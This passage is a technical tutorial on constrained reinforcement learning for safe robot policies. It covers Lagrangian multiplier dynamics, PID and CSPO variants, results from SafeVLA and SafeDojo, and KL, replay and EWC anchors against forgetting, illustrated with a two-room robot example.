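$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big[J_R(\pi) - \lambda\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)\Big].$$

If a policy is over budget, a larger $\lambda$ lowers the bracket, so the inner minimum is minus infinity and the policy cannot attain the outer maximum. If the policy is within budget, the minimum is at $\lambda = 0$, where the bracket equals the return. The expression therefore has the same solution as the original constrained problem. Paternain and colleagues proved that the duality gap is zero, so we can swap the maximum and the minimum without changing the value.

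Training approximates this by taking a small step on each side in turn. The policy's weights $\theta$ move up the gradient of the bracket, and $\lambda$ moves down it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta_\theta\big(\nabla_\theta J_R - \lambda \nabla_\theta J_C\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta_\lambda (J_C - d)\big).$$

So $\lambda$ rises while cost exceeds the budget and falls while cost is below it. In a policy-gradient method, the first update amounts to replacing the ordinary advantage with $A_R - \lambda A_C$. Adding PPO's clipping gives *PPO-Lagrangian*.

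The table shows room A with $\eta_\lambda = 0.5$ and a budget of 0.1, starting from $\lambda = 0$. In each round the robot adopts the best policy for the current $\lambda$ and takes the fast route in a tie.

| Round | λ | Best route | Expected cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | Fast | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | Fast | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | Fast | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.45 | Fast | 0.4 | 0.60 |
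| 5 | 0.60 | Fast | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.75 | Fast (tie) | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 0.90 | Slow | 0 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 0.85 | Slow | 0 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.80 | Slow | 0 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.75 | Fast (tie) | 0.4 | 0.90 |

Rounds 6 to 9 then repeat forever. The robot takes the fast route in one round out of four, so the average over rounds is the mixture that exactly meets the budget, with a success of 0.775. But no single round contains that mixture, so an engineer who stops training and deploys the latest policy gets either a robot at four times its budget or one that never takes the fast route. A smaller $\eta_\lambda$ makes $\lambda$ swing less, but the robot still alternates between the two routes.

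### Why a trained policy is exposed

Real training moves the policy only part of the way to the best response. We model this by changing the logit of the fast route in each round by $0.3 - 0.4\lambda$, the difference between the two routes' combined advantages. We start from the reference policy and update $\lambda$ before the policy in every round.

| Updates | λ | Trips by fast route | Success | Expected cost |
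|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% | 0.970 | 0.360 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 95% | 0.984 | 0.379 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 90% | 0.970 | 0.360 |
| 18 | 2.04 | 22% | 0.766 | 0.088 |
| 26 | 1.76 | 0.7% | 0.702 | 0.003 |
| 46 | 0.76 | 0.01% | 0.700 | 0.000 |
| 62 | 0 | 0.2% | 0.701 | 0.001 |
| 80 | 0 | 29% | 0.788 | 0.118 |

During the first five updates the penalty is too weak to outweigh the reward, so fine-tuning for safety makes the robot clip the hazard more often. After ten updates the robot clips the hazard as often as it did at the start, but $\lambda$ is nearly twice the 0.75 at which the routes score equally. The robot first meets the budget after 18 updates, when $\lambda$ is at its peak of 2.04, and the penalty keeps pushing the policy away from the fast route. The robot then takes that route on fewer than 1% of trips for about 40 updates, until $\lambda$ has fallen to zero and the reward has had time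 to shift the policy back. With no penalty left, the robot goes over budget again.

The fall is slow because $\lambda$ can decrease less in one round than it can increase. It can rise by up to $\eta_\lambda(c_{\max} - d)$, where $c_{\max}$ is the highest expected cost any policy can have, but fall by at most $\eta_\lambda d$. In room A these limits are 0.15 and 0.05. A tighter budget widens the difference, and with a budget of zero $\lambda$ can never fall.

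A policy that starts further over budget also accumulates a larger $\lambda$. If the robot had started untrained, choosing each route half the time, $\lambda$ would have peaked at about 1.6 instead of 2.04. Starting the trained robot with $\lambda$ at the correct value of 0.75 doesn't solve the problem, because $\lambda$ still climbs to 1.84 while the policy adjusts. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) likewise argues that a lucky initial multiplier isn't enough, because each update only partly optimises the policy.

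The excess penalty can also cause forgetting. In the two-weight network from earlier, success in room B was 0.63 when the robot met the budget exactly, but it would be about 0.03 at the lowest point of the overshoot.

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) describes a similar early rise in a real training run, although its constraint keeps a robot policy close to a behaviour policy rather than making it safe. The two policies started far apart, and the multiplier quickly rose above 1, so the constraint dominated the updates. The multiplier then declined gradually to about 0.3 as the policy moved closer to the behaviour policy. In safe reinforcement learning, the decline is often less orderly. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a repeating cycle in which the penalty is too small to prevent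 violations, then severely overshoots and makes the policy over-conservative.

### Making the multiplier respond sooner

One common remedy divides the combined advantage by $1 + \lambda$:

$$A = \frac{A_R - \lambda A_C}{1 + \lambda}.$$

The weights on reward and cost now add up to 1, so a large $\lambda$ cannot inflate the size of an update. At $\lambda = 2.04$, reward has a weight of 0.33 and cost 0.67. This rescaling doesn't change which route has the higher advantage, and it doesn't reduce the delay. In our example it raises the peak of $\lambda$ to about 3, because the policy takes smaller steps while $\lambda$ accumulates as fast as before.

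#### Proportional and derivative terms

Stooke and colleagues address the delay itself. They observe that the usual update makes $\lambda$ a running total of past excess cost, which engineers call *integral control*. When an integral controller is badly tuned, $\lambda$ and the cost oscillate, with $\lambda$ a quarter of a cycle behind, so $\lambda$ peaks just as the cost falls back to the budget. The room A table shows this pattern, and so does their run with a simulated four-legged robot.

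Their analysis treats training as continuous. Let $x$ be the network's weights, $f$ the negative of the return and $g$ the excess cost, and write $\dot x$ for the rate of change of $x$. The two updates become $\dot x = -\nabla f - \lambda \nabla g$ and $\dot\lambda = \alpha g$. Differentiating the first and substituting the second gives

$$\ddot x + A\dot x + \alpha g \nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g.$$

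This is the equation of a weight on a spring, with $A$ acting as the friction. In room A, return and cost are both linear in the probability of the fast route, so $A$ is zero and nothing damps the swings.

Adding a term *proportional* to the current excess cost changes the second equation to $\dot\lambda = \alpha g + \beta \dot g$, and the friction becomes $A + \beta \nabla g \nabla g^\top$. The extra term can add friction but never remove it. A further *derivative* term responds to how fast the cost is changing, so it can raise the penalty before the budget is broken, although Stooke and colleagues warn that it may cause instability. With all three terms, and $e_k$ for the excess cost in round $k$, the rule is

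$$\lambda_k = \max\Big(0,\; K_I \sum_{i \le k} e_i + K_P\, e_k + K_D\,(e_k - e_{k-1})\Big),$$

which is *PID control*, a standard technique in industrial machinery.

Adding only a proportional term ($K_P = 5$, with $K_I = 0.5$ as before) raises the multiplier to 1.43 in the first round, so the fast route becomes less likely from the start. In room A, the robot meets the budget after 16 updates, and its use of the fast route never falls below about 20%, so its success stays within 0.02 of the best possible. The lowest success in room B is about 0.60 rather than 0.03. Better control therefore removes the damage from overshooting, but the shared weight still does some damage.

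Stooke and colleagues report that PID control damped the cost oscillations and set a new state of the art on Safety Gym. *Saute RL* (2022), however, found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. On a task in which a simulated car drives to goals, both scored 2.91, with average costs of 13.7 for PID and 16.7 for the ordinary method. The gains $K_I$, $K_P$ and $K_D$ also need tuning, and values that work on one task may fail on another. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more general controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. It includes PID control and the ordinary Lagrangian method as special cases.

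#### A correction that disappears within the budget

CSPO, the method by Belouadah and colleagues that aims to remove only a fraction of the excess cost at a time, can also be read as a change to the multiplier. Its policy update uses

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0, g)}{\|\nabla g\|^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the excess to remove. The second term appears as soon as the policy goes over budget and vanishes once it returns, so it leaves no accumulated penalty behind. Because it does part of the work, $\lambda$ itself can change more slowly. It also leaves the solutions of the original problem unchanged, since it is zero for every policy within the budget.

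Dividing by the squared gradient makes the correction stronger where cost responds weakly to the network's weights. That could matter for a trained policy that almost always chooses the same action. In room A, cost changes by 0.036 per unit of logit when the robot takes the fast route on 90% of trips, but by 0.1 when it takes that route on 50%. For the same excess cost, the correction to the multiplier is therefore almost eight times as large at 90%.

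Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. The table gives the return for four of them, with the cost in brackets. Recovery time is the average number of training epochs needed to get back within the limit after a violation.

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID | Recovery time, same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 3.1, 7.1, 6.5 |
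| Car, goals | 27.1 (24.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) | 4.2, 7.2, 6.1 |
| Ant, speed limit | 3,232 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) | 5.2, 14.0, 8.9 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 2,008 (15.5) | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) | 8.2, 26.3, 9.3 |

CSPO recovered faster than both of these methods on all nine tasks, and it had the best return within the cost limit on the four navigation tasks. On the half-cheetah, however, its cost was only 15.5 against a limit of 25, and its return was 28% lower than PID control's. This looks overly conservative, though results varied a lot between seeds. PID control did very badly on the goal tasks, so quick recovery and a high return don't always go together.

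CSPO is still sensitive to the starting value of $\lambda$, though less so than PPO-Lagrangian. At 0.1, training began too cautiously and ended with lower returns and part of the budget unused, while values from 0.001 to 0.05 gave similar results. The fraction $\alpha$ had to be set to 0.3 for navigation tasks and 0.85 for speed-limit tasks. Belouadah and colleagues caution that their correction depends on accurate cost gradients, which are hard to estimate when costs are sparse. All these policies were trained from scratch, so the recovery times apply to violations during ordinary learning, not to a trained policy whose budget is suddenly tightened.

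### SafeVLA

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did start from a trained policy, SPOC-DINOv2, which had learned household tasks by imitating expert demonstrations in simulation. (SafeVLA-Bench, the set of measurements by Fan and colleagues, is a separate project.) The policy takes an instruction and images from two cameras, one facing the direction of travel and one facing the arm, and picks one of 20 actions, such as moving 20 cm or rotating the gripper.

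Zhang and colleagues first needed situations in which this robot would do something unsafe. They drew on 150,000 procedurally generated houses and a library of 800,000 objects, and concentrated on five kinds of hazard, each with its own automatic test:

- *Corners*: the robot collides in a confined space, often repeatedly.
- *Blind spots*: it hits something that it saw a moment ago but that is now out of view.
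- *Fragile collections*: while handling one object, it disturbs others clustered nearby.
- *Critical points*: it knocks down something precariously placed, such as a knife on the edge of a table. The simulator finds such objects by giving everything a tiny push and seeing what moves.
- *Dangerous equipment*: it touches something hazardous, such as a lit stove.

Each violation has a cost of 1. When a violation consists of a sequence of events, the cost is assigned to the last step. The five costs are summed and share one budget, so a reduction in one kind of violation can offset an increase in another.

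The resulting benchmark, *Safety-CHORES*, has three tasks: finding an object somewhere in the house, picking up an object in view, and fetching, which combines the two. Each attempt can last up to 600 steps. The tests used houses that were not in the training set, with 200 attempts at finding, 171 at picking up and 172 at fetching.

Zhang and colleagues trained with the form of PPO-Lagrangian that divides by $1+\lambda$, which they took partly from Safe RLHF, a method for language models. The multiplier started at 0.001 with a step size of 0.035. They set the budget at 20% of the cost that FLaRe, a method that fine-tunes on task reward alone, had at the end of its training. Training ran for 15 million steps on each of the two simpler tasks and 25 million on fetching.

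FLaRe started from the same imitation-trained model and trained for at least as many steps, so it is the main baseline. A second version of FLaRe subtracted safety cost from reward at a fixed rate. The other baselines included more imitation-trained models, some given the target's true location, and Poliformer, a navigation policy trained entirely by reinforcement learning. The table gives success rates, with average safety cost per attempt in brackets.

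| Policy | Find | Pick up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 43.0% (13.5) | 86.0% (10.3) | 14.0% (14.0) |
| FLaRe | 82.2% (12.4) | 91.2% (7.1) | 60.5% (43.4) |
| FLaRe with fixed penalty | 75.0% (4.8) | 91.8% (7.5) | 45.0% (18.2) |
| SafeVLA | 86.5% (1.9) | 92.8% (0.4) | 63.7% (8.1) |

#### What the headline figures compare

The SafeVLA paper reports an 83.58% cut in safety cost and a 3.85% gain in success. Both figures compare SafeVLA with FLaRe, not with the policy SafeVLA started from.

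The costs across the three tasks add up to 62.80 for FLaRe and 10.31 for SafeVLA, a fall of 83.58%. Fetching contributes two-thirds of that fall, since it was by far the costliest task for FLaRe. (Another table in the paper gives SafeVLA's cost on fetching as 8.98 instead of 8.08, which would make the overall cut 82.1%.)

The 3.85% gain is relative. Average success is 78% for FLaRe and 81% for SafeVLA, a difference of three percentage points ($0.81/0.78 \approx 1.0385$). The largest gain on any single task, 4.3 points on finding objects, is only about 1.2 standard errors with 200 attempts per policy. The results are much stronger evidence that success did not fall than that it rose.

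Compared with the starting policy, the cost fell by 73% and average success rose from 48% to 81%, though we might have expected success to fall.

### Why success did not fall

Most of that improvement came from extra training on the task. The starting policy had only imitated demonstrations and fetched the object in 14% of attempts, so it was far from the best policy available. FLaRe raised average success to 78% without any constraint. A safe policy could therefore beat the starting policy even if the constraint reduced performance. FLaRe is the better baseline for measuring that reduction, and the comparison suggests it was small or zero at this budget.

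Corners and blind spots account for 96% of FLaRe's total safety cost. A robot stuck in a corner incurs safety cost at every collision and also fails to find its object, so learning to avoid corners both lowers cost and raises success. FLaRe's results fit this explanation, since attempts with higher safety cost were more likely to fail (the correlation between cost and success was −0.39). SafeVLA lowered the corner cost from 7.79 to 0.54 and the blind-spot cost from 3.73 to 1.09. Contact with dangerous equipment was rare for both methods, but its cost rose from 0.020 to 0.065.

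For SafeVLA the correlation was weaker, at −0.18, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety had become largely independent of success. The p-value was 0.014, so the correlation was not significant at their 1% threshold but would have been at the more usual 5%.

These are raw success rates, so they include successful attempts in which violations occurred. They probably understate the method's benefit, because safe success would have risen by more than raw success if violations had become rarer within successful attempts. But they don't measure how often the robot does its job without any violation.

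Finally, SafeVLA averaged 1.9 violations per attempt at finding objects, below its limit of about 2.3 (20% of FLaRe's converged cost). When Zhang and colleagues halved the limit to 10%, they saw signs of a slight drop in success, as we would expect if tightening the limit barely affects success near 20% but begins to reduce it below that.

The length of the run may explain why $\lambda$ did not ruin the policy, which started at almost six times its budget. The training curves show $\lambda$ rising quickly at first and cost dropping below the limit within about a million steps, then staying there. That left another 14 million steps to adjust $\lambda$ and recover any lost success. At 4,096 steps per update, the whole run had roughly 3,700 updates, while the first overshoot in our room A example lasted 60. Success on this task also rose rapidly during the first million steps, so no drop was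 visible while cost fell.

The multiplier rule mattered less than the instability of Lagrangian methods might suggest. With PID control, the results on finding and fetching were similar to those in the table, but success at picking up fell to 86.2% and its cost rose to 2.3. The training scenes mattered more, since a multiplier can only penalise violations that occur in the training data. When Zhang and colleagues used the same algorithm in simple one-room scenes without the five hazards, success at finding objects dropped to 64.5% and cost rose to 5.0.

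SafeVLA also did better than the starting policy in 81 unfamiliar types of scene, including hospitals and shops. It succeeded in 39% of attempts with an average safety cost of 1.0, compared with 28% and 14.4 for the starting policy. However, the task was still to find objects, and none of the tests covers an ability that fine-tuning left out, where forgetting would appear.

### Predicting safety costs with a video model

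SafeVLA learned from thousands of simulated collisions, which would be undesirable on a real robot. *SafeDojo* (2026) replaces the simulator during fine-tuning with a *world model*, a network that generates video predicting the result of a proposed sequence of actions. The policy proposes eight control steps at a time, the world model generates the matching frames, and the policy uses those frames to choose its next eight steps. A second network scores each frame for task success, and a third estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. For each set of four tasks, these networks learned from 1,500 recorded attempts, half of which contained a collision.

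For each starting situation, the policy makes 16 imagined attempts. SafeDojo compares each attempt with its group's average, separately for reward and for cost, and combines the two results as $A_R - \lambda A_C$. Because this needs no trained critic, it avoids the damage a badly initialised cost critic can do. The cost of an attempt is the average collision probability over its 16 riskiest steps, with a budget of 0.2.

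The experiments used the tabletop scenes with added obstacles that Hu, Liu and colleagues built for *VLSA*. All methods started from the same VLA model, already fine-tuned on collision-free demonstrations. The table gives averages over the four sets of tasks, with obstacles close to the target, as in training. The last column covers only the longest tasks.

| Policy | Raw success | Safe success | Raw success, long tasks |
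|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 52.1% | 39.0% | 45.0% |
| Starting policy with VLSA's filter | 32.4% | 28.5% | 13.0% |
| Reward-only PPO | 54.1% | 39.9% | 49.0% |
| SafeVLA's method | 54.3% | 45.0% | 38.0% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 45.0% |

These results come from an independent test of SafeVLA's method, using a different model and a starting policy already trained on safe demonstrations. Safe success rose by 6 points and raw success by 2, far less than the 33-point gain in the original paper. On the long tasks, raw success fell by 7 points, while it rose by 4 with reward-only PPO. So the lack of a trade-off on Safety-CHORES does not extend to every task. The filter did much worse here than in Hu, Liu and colleagues' experiments, where it raised average success.

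SafeDojo and SafeVLA's method had almost the same safe success rates, 49.6% and 49.5%, when obstacles stood further from the target but in the arm's path, an arrangement the policies had not trained on. On real robot arms, SafeDojo averaged 76% raw success and 70% safe success over five tasks, the best of the methods tested, but the number of trials was modest.

SafeDojo also shows that the multiplier's starting value can matter a lot in a short run. On one task, an initial $\lambda$ of 0.2 led to 74% raw success and 58% safe success. An initial value of 0.6 led to 36% and 26%, so the stronger penalty lowered even safe success. The run had only 20 to 100 policy updates. With a step size of 0.05 and a budget of 0.2, $\lambda$ falls by at most 0.01 per update, which happens when the predicted cost is zero, so going from 0.6 to 0.2 takes at least 40 updates.

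The final policy's average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the budget. This cost is a network's estimate of the riskiest moments in an imagined video, so the gap is weaker evidence of over-conservatism than it would be with exact costs. *SafeDojo* cautions that meeting this budget does not establish that the real robot meets its own. The estimator was good at ranking risky steps above safe ones, scoring 91% to 97%, where guessing would score 50%. But the training labels recorded only whether contact occurred, not how hard it was, and errors in the generated video can build up over long tasks.

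SafeDojo's objective includes a penalty on KL divergence from the starting policy, but its weight was zero in the experiments, which relied on clipping to limit each update. SafeVLA's loss has no such penalty. Neither method therefore limits how far the policy can drift from the starting policy over a whole run.

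## Keeping the policy close to its reference

Training needs an *anchor* to limit total drift. An anchor is a term or rule that refers to the reference policy, and it can act on the policy's outputs, its training data or its weights. This choice determines whether the anchor protects abilities that fine-tuning never exercises, such as crossing room B.

### Outputs, data and weights

An output anchor compares the policy with a frozen copy of the reference and subtracts a penalty for the difference:

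$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The weights can change freely as long as the action probabilities stay close to the reference policy's. But like CPO's KL limit, the penalty usually covers only the states that the current policy visits, so it does not directly protect behavior in room B. In our two-weight network, it does not favor lowering $\theta_1$ alone over lowering both weights.

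A data anchor mixes earlier situations into fine-tuning. The policy either imitates recorded actions (*replay*) or is penalised for departing from the reference on stored states. With some recorded trips across room B in the training data, any fall in $\theta_2$ increases the loss, so training ends up lowering only $\theta_1$. The anchor protects behaviour only in situations the stored data cover. If the recordings contain violations, fine-tuning also trains the policy to repeat them.

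The source of the training data also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that imitation reinforces only the strategies in the demonstrations, while reinforcement learning strengthens every valid strategy the model already has. In its experiments, the demonstrations came from a large Qwen model, and a Gemma model trained to imitate them forgot much more broadly than a smaller Qwen model trained the same way. But the imitation-trained Qwen model beat the reinforcement-learning models on a science test outside the training data.

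A weight anchor penalises changes to the network itself. The best-known one, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), comes from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They treat training as finding the most probable weights given the data. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(\theta \mid \text{old}, \text{new}) = \log p(\text{new} \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid \text{old}) + \text{constant}.$$

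The first term on the right is the usual training objective on the new data. The second contains everything the old data revealed about the weights. It is too complex to compute, so EWC approximates it by a bell curve centred on the old weights, which gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\big(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{ref}}\big)^2.$$

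Here $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the *Fisher information* $F_i$ measures how strongly weight $i$ affects the outputs on the old data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that is stiffer for the weights that matter most. CPO's matrix $H$ contains the same kind of information, but CPO measures it on current data and uses the whole matrix, while EWC keeps only the diagonal.

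We can work out EWC's effect on the robot by treating success in room B as a single right-or-wrong action. A weight that feeds directly into the logit of a choice with probability $p$ has a Fisher value of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 at $p = 0.9$. Measured in room B alone, the values are 0 for $\theta_1$ and 0.09 for $\theta_2$. Measured equally in both rooms, they are 0.045 and 0.09, so $\theta_1$ moves twice as far as $\theta_2$. The table shows the change that meets the budget with the smallest penalty under each anchor. Success in room A is 0.775 in every row.

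| Anchor | Change in θ₁ | Change in θ₂ | Success in room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or KL penalty in room A only | −1.65 | −1.65 | 0.63 |
| Equal penalty on both weights | −1.65 | −1.65 | 0.63 |
| EWC, Fisher values from both rooms | −2.20 | −1.10 | 0.75 |
| EWC, Fisher values from room B | −3.30 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Replay of trips across room B | −3.30 | 0 | 0.90 |

EWC therefore works best when engineers leave out the situations in which behaviour has to change. If they include room A, EWC also preserves the habit of taking the fast route.

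Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that penalizing changes to every weight equally can also leave a network too little freedom to learn new tasks. They trained a network on one set of digit images with shuffled pixels, then on others shuffled differently. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier sets. An equal penalty reduced the forgetting but made the new sets harder to learn, while EWC let the network retain the old sets and learn the new ones. On sequences of ten Atari games, where a total score of 10 meant human level on every game, plain training stayed below 1, while a network trained with EWC learned several games.

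*Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that the original derivation of EWC covers only two tasks, and that its extension to longer sequences is disputed. This could matter if the building's owner tightens the budget a second time. EWC also retained less than behavioural cloning in Wołczyk and colleagues' NetHack experiments.

Low-rank adaptation restricts the directions in which the weights can move, but the restriction isn't based on how those directions affect old abilities. If our network could only change both weights equally, success in room B would still fall to 0.63.

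### A smoother response to the multiplier

An output anchor has a second use, which is to stabilise a Lagrangian method. For a single decision, define

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(a) - \lambda c(a)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\big[r(a) - \lambda c(a)\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

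The left-hand side is the anchored objective without the constant $\lambda d$. On the right, only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best anchored policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference with each action reweighted by its score. *Retaining by Doing* states this result for reward alone. In a task with many steps, the score includes expected future reward and cost, and later KL penalties.

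With $\beta = 0.1$, the logit of the fast route in room A is

$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} + \frac{(1 - 0.4\lambda) - 0.7}{0.1} = 5.20 - 4\lambda.$$

The budget requires a probability of 0.25, or a logit of −1.10, so $\lambda$ must be about 1.57. Without the anchor, $\lambda$ was 0.75.

| λ | Fast route without anchor | Fast route with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 96% |
| 0.75 | Any share (tie) | 90% |
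| 1.00 | 0% | 77% |
| 1.25 | 0% | 55% |
| 1.57 | 0% | 25% |
| 2.00 | 0% | 6% |

With the anchor, the best policy changes gradually as $\lambda$ rises instead of switching abruptly at 0.75. Suppose the robot adopts the best anchored policy in each round and $\lambda$ starts at zero, with the same step size of 0.5 as before. Then $\lambda$ climbs towards 1.57 and never passes it. The robot takes the fast route on 29% of trips after 20 updates and on 26% after 30. An engineer who stops training there gets a policy close to the best mixture, rather than one that always takes the same route. The policy is still slightly over budget because it approaches the budget only from above.

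The anchor must be strong enough for the multiplier's step size. With $\beta$ below about 0.0075, small errors in $\lambda$ grow each round and the swings return. The multiplier also no longer equals the slope of the frontier. Of its value of 1.57, only 0.75 reflects the trade-off between reward and cost, and the other 0.82 offsets the anchor.

### How well divergence predicts forgetting

A KL penalty measured only on the new task can still protect earlier abilities indirectly if policies that stay closer to the reference on that task tend to forget less elsewhere. *RL's Razor* tested this on a small network that had learned to recognise both clothing and digits. The researchers fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones, and accepted any digit of the correct parity as an answer. Many output patterns solve this task perfectly, so the researchers could compare networks with the same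 accuracy but very different KL divergences from the original network.

Forgetting on the clothing images followed the same curve for every training method when plotted against the KL divergence from the original network on the new task. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). Weight changes predicted forgetting much less well, with an $R^2$ of 0.58 when weighted by Fisher information and 0.34 when simply added up. In language models, KL divergence predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.71.

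The researchers also worked out which correct labels would require the smallest divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, because they changed the target distribution and forgetting changed as predicted. But they do not know why a larger shift on the new task damages old abilities, and they did not test the largest models.

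The link between divergence and forgetting is less consistent in later results. *Retaining by Doing* found a correlation of 0.52 between them across its models, methods and tasks. Reinforcement learning had the smallest divergences and the least forgetting, but within supervised training, a larger divergence did not always come with more forgetting. When a Llama model learned general-knowledge questions from its own answers, its divergence was 39 and its other abilities fell by 35 points. When it learned from a larger model's answers, its divergence was 48 and its other abilities fell by 29 points. Each divergence was measured on only 100 examples, so some of the inconsistency may be noise.

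*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* reports a reversal, in which the model trained with reinforcement learning had the larger divergence but kept more of its earlier abilities. This does not directly test the claim in *RL's Razor*, because the paper measured divergence on the old tasks instead of the new one. The comparison also involved a single model, and the reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, so the two methods had different starting points.

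Divergence in room A does not determine success in room B, because in the two-room network the same divergence is compatible with success of 0.63 or 0.90. Strictly prohibiting the fast route creates a further problem. The best predictor of forgetting in *RL's Razor* was $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which is infinite if the robot stops taking that route altogether, even if its ability in room B is intact. The usual penalty, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, is only 2.3 in that case.

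#### Removing the penalty

*Retaining by Doing* trained language models with reinforcement learning, both with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy ($\beta = 0.05$) and without one. Removing the penalty made little difference to learning or forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Forgetting was already low without the penalty because the models learned from their own outputs.

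An experiment on simulated excavators gave the opposite result. Zhai, Terenzi and colleagues (2025), in *ExT*, first trained a network with about 25 million parameters to imitate demonstrations of digging, dumping soil and moving the empty arm. They then fine-tuned its digging with PPO for one of three new conditions: a stair-shaped limit on digging depth, unfamiliar soil or a smaller bucket. Their recipe combined

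- a KL penalty towards the frozen original policy, with $\beta = 0.02$
- a critic trained for 100 steps on the original policy's behaviour before fine-tuning
- a learning rate for the policy that started at $10^{-5}$ and fell to $10^{-7}$
- only a small bonus for random actions.

Without the KL penalty, the arm's positioning errors grew substantially under all three conditions, although the robot was supposed to change only how it dug. With the penalty, the arm kept much more of its accuracy. The penalty barely changed digging success under the new conditions (−0.6, −0.4 and +1.3 percentage points).

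The excavator network may have needed the penalty because it was far smaller than the language models. But anchoring was also easier there than it would be in room A. The penalty could discourage changes that digging did not need, whereas the robot's budget fixes how far its behaviour in room A must move. The new depth limit is the closest of the three conditions to a safety constraint, since exceeding it counted as failure. But even for that condition, Zhai and colleagues used a reward and ended failed attempts, without a separate safety cost or budget.

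They used replay in a separate supervised experiment. They took a network that could already dig and move the arm and trained it on 1,000 demonstrations of dumping soil, mixed with 500 old digging episodes and 350 old arm movements. It dumped successfully in 96% of trials, still dug successfully 98% of the time and positioned the arm within 1.5 cm on average. They did not report a version without replay, so we cannot tell how much replay contributed to the retention.

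### When the reference is unsafe

Fine-tuning has to change the reference policy in the states where it is unsafe. An anchor of equal strength in every state therefore resists this correction as much as it resists damage. If $\lambda$ were fixed at 0.75, for example, the anchored robot would still take the fast route on 90% of trips, as the reference does.

An adjustable multiplier $\lambda$ can overcome the resistance, but slowly. In room A, $\lambda$ must reach $0.75 + 8.24\beta$, which is about 9 at $\beta = 1$. It rises by at most 0.15 per round, so the robot would stay over budget for at least 60 rounds.

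An anchor to the reference resists a constraint more strongly when the reference violates it more often. Suppose a language model must never give a harmful answer, and a share $h$ of the reference's answers are harmful. A lemma in *RL's Razor* implies that the closest policy that complies is the reference with the harmful answers removed and the probabilities of the others scaled up. Its divergence from the reference is $-\ln(1-h)$, which is only 0.05 if 5% of the reference's answers are harmful but 2.3 if 90% are.

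Even after the policy meets its budget, the anchor can lower success by spreading the correction over the wrong states. Suppose the robot also crosses a room C, where the fast route has the same success and cost as in room A, but the slow route succeeds 95% of the time. The reference takes the fast route on 90% of trips in both rooms, and the budget of 0.1 applies to their average cost. The best policy always takes the slow route in room C, where doing so lowers success only slightly, and takes the fast route on half its trips in room A, for an average success of 0.90.

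With $\beta = 1$, the robot instead takes the fast route on 27% of trips in room A and 23% in room C, because two moderate departures from the reference are penalized less than one large one. Average success is 0.872, so the anchor causes an avoidable drop of 0.028. With $\beta = 0.1$, the drop is 0.008.

#### Weaker or moving anchors

One remedy is to weaken the anchor only where the reference is unsafe. Room A could have $\beta = 0.01$, which requires a multiplier of only 0.83, while a stored sample of trips keeps a strong anchor on room B. This requires knowing which states are unsafe. It may also not be enough if the reference never takes the safe action, because the anchored solution multiplies the reference's probabilities, so an action with zero probability stays at zero.

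Another remedy is to replace the reference with the current policy from time to time, so that the anchor stops pulling towards old violations. But each replacement lets the policy move further, and the moves add up. If we replace the reference after every round in room A, the logit of the fast route changes by $(0.3 - 0.4\lambda)/\beta$ each time and settles only when $\lambda$ is back at 0.75. With $\beta = 1$, this is exactly the unanchored process in which $\lambda$ overshot. Replacing the reference this often removes the anchor's damping and its limit on total drift along with its pull towards old violations.

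### Replaying only safe behaviour

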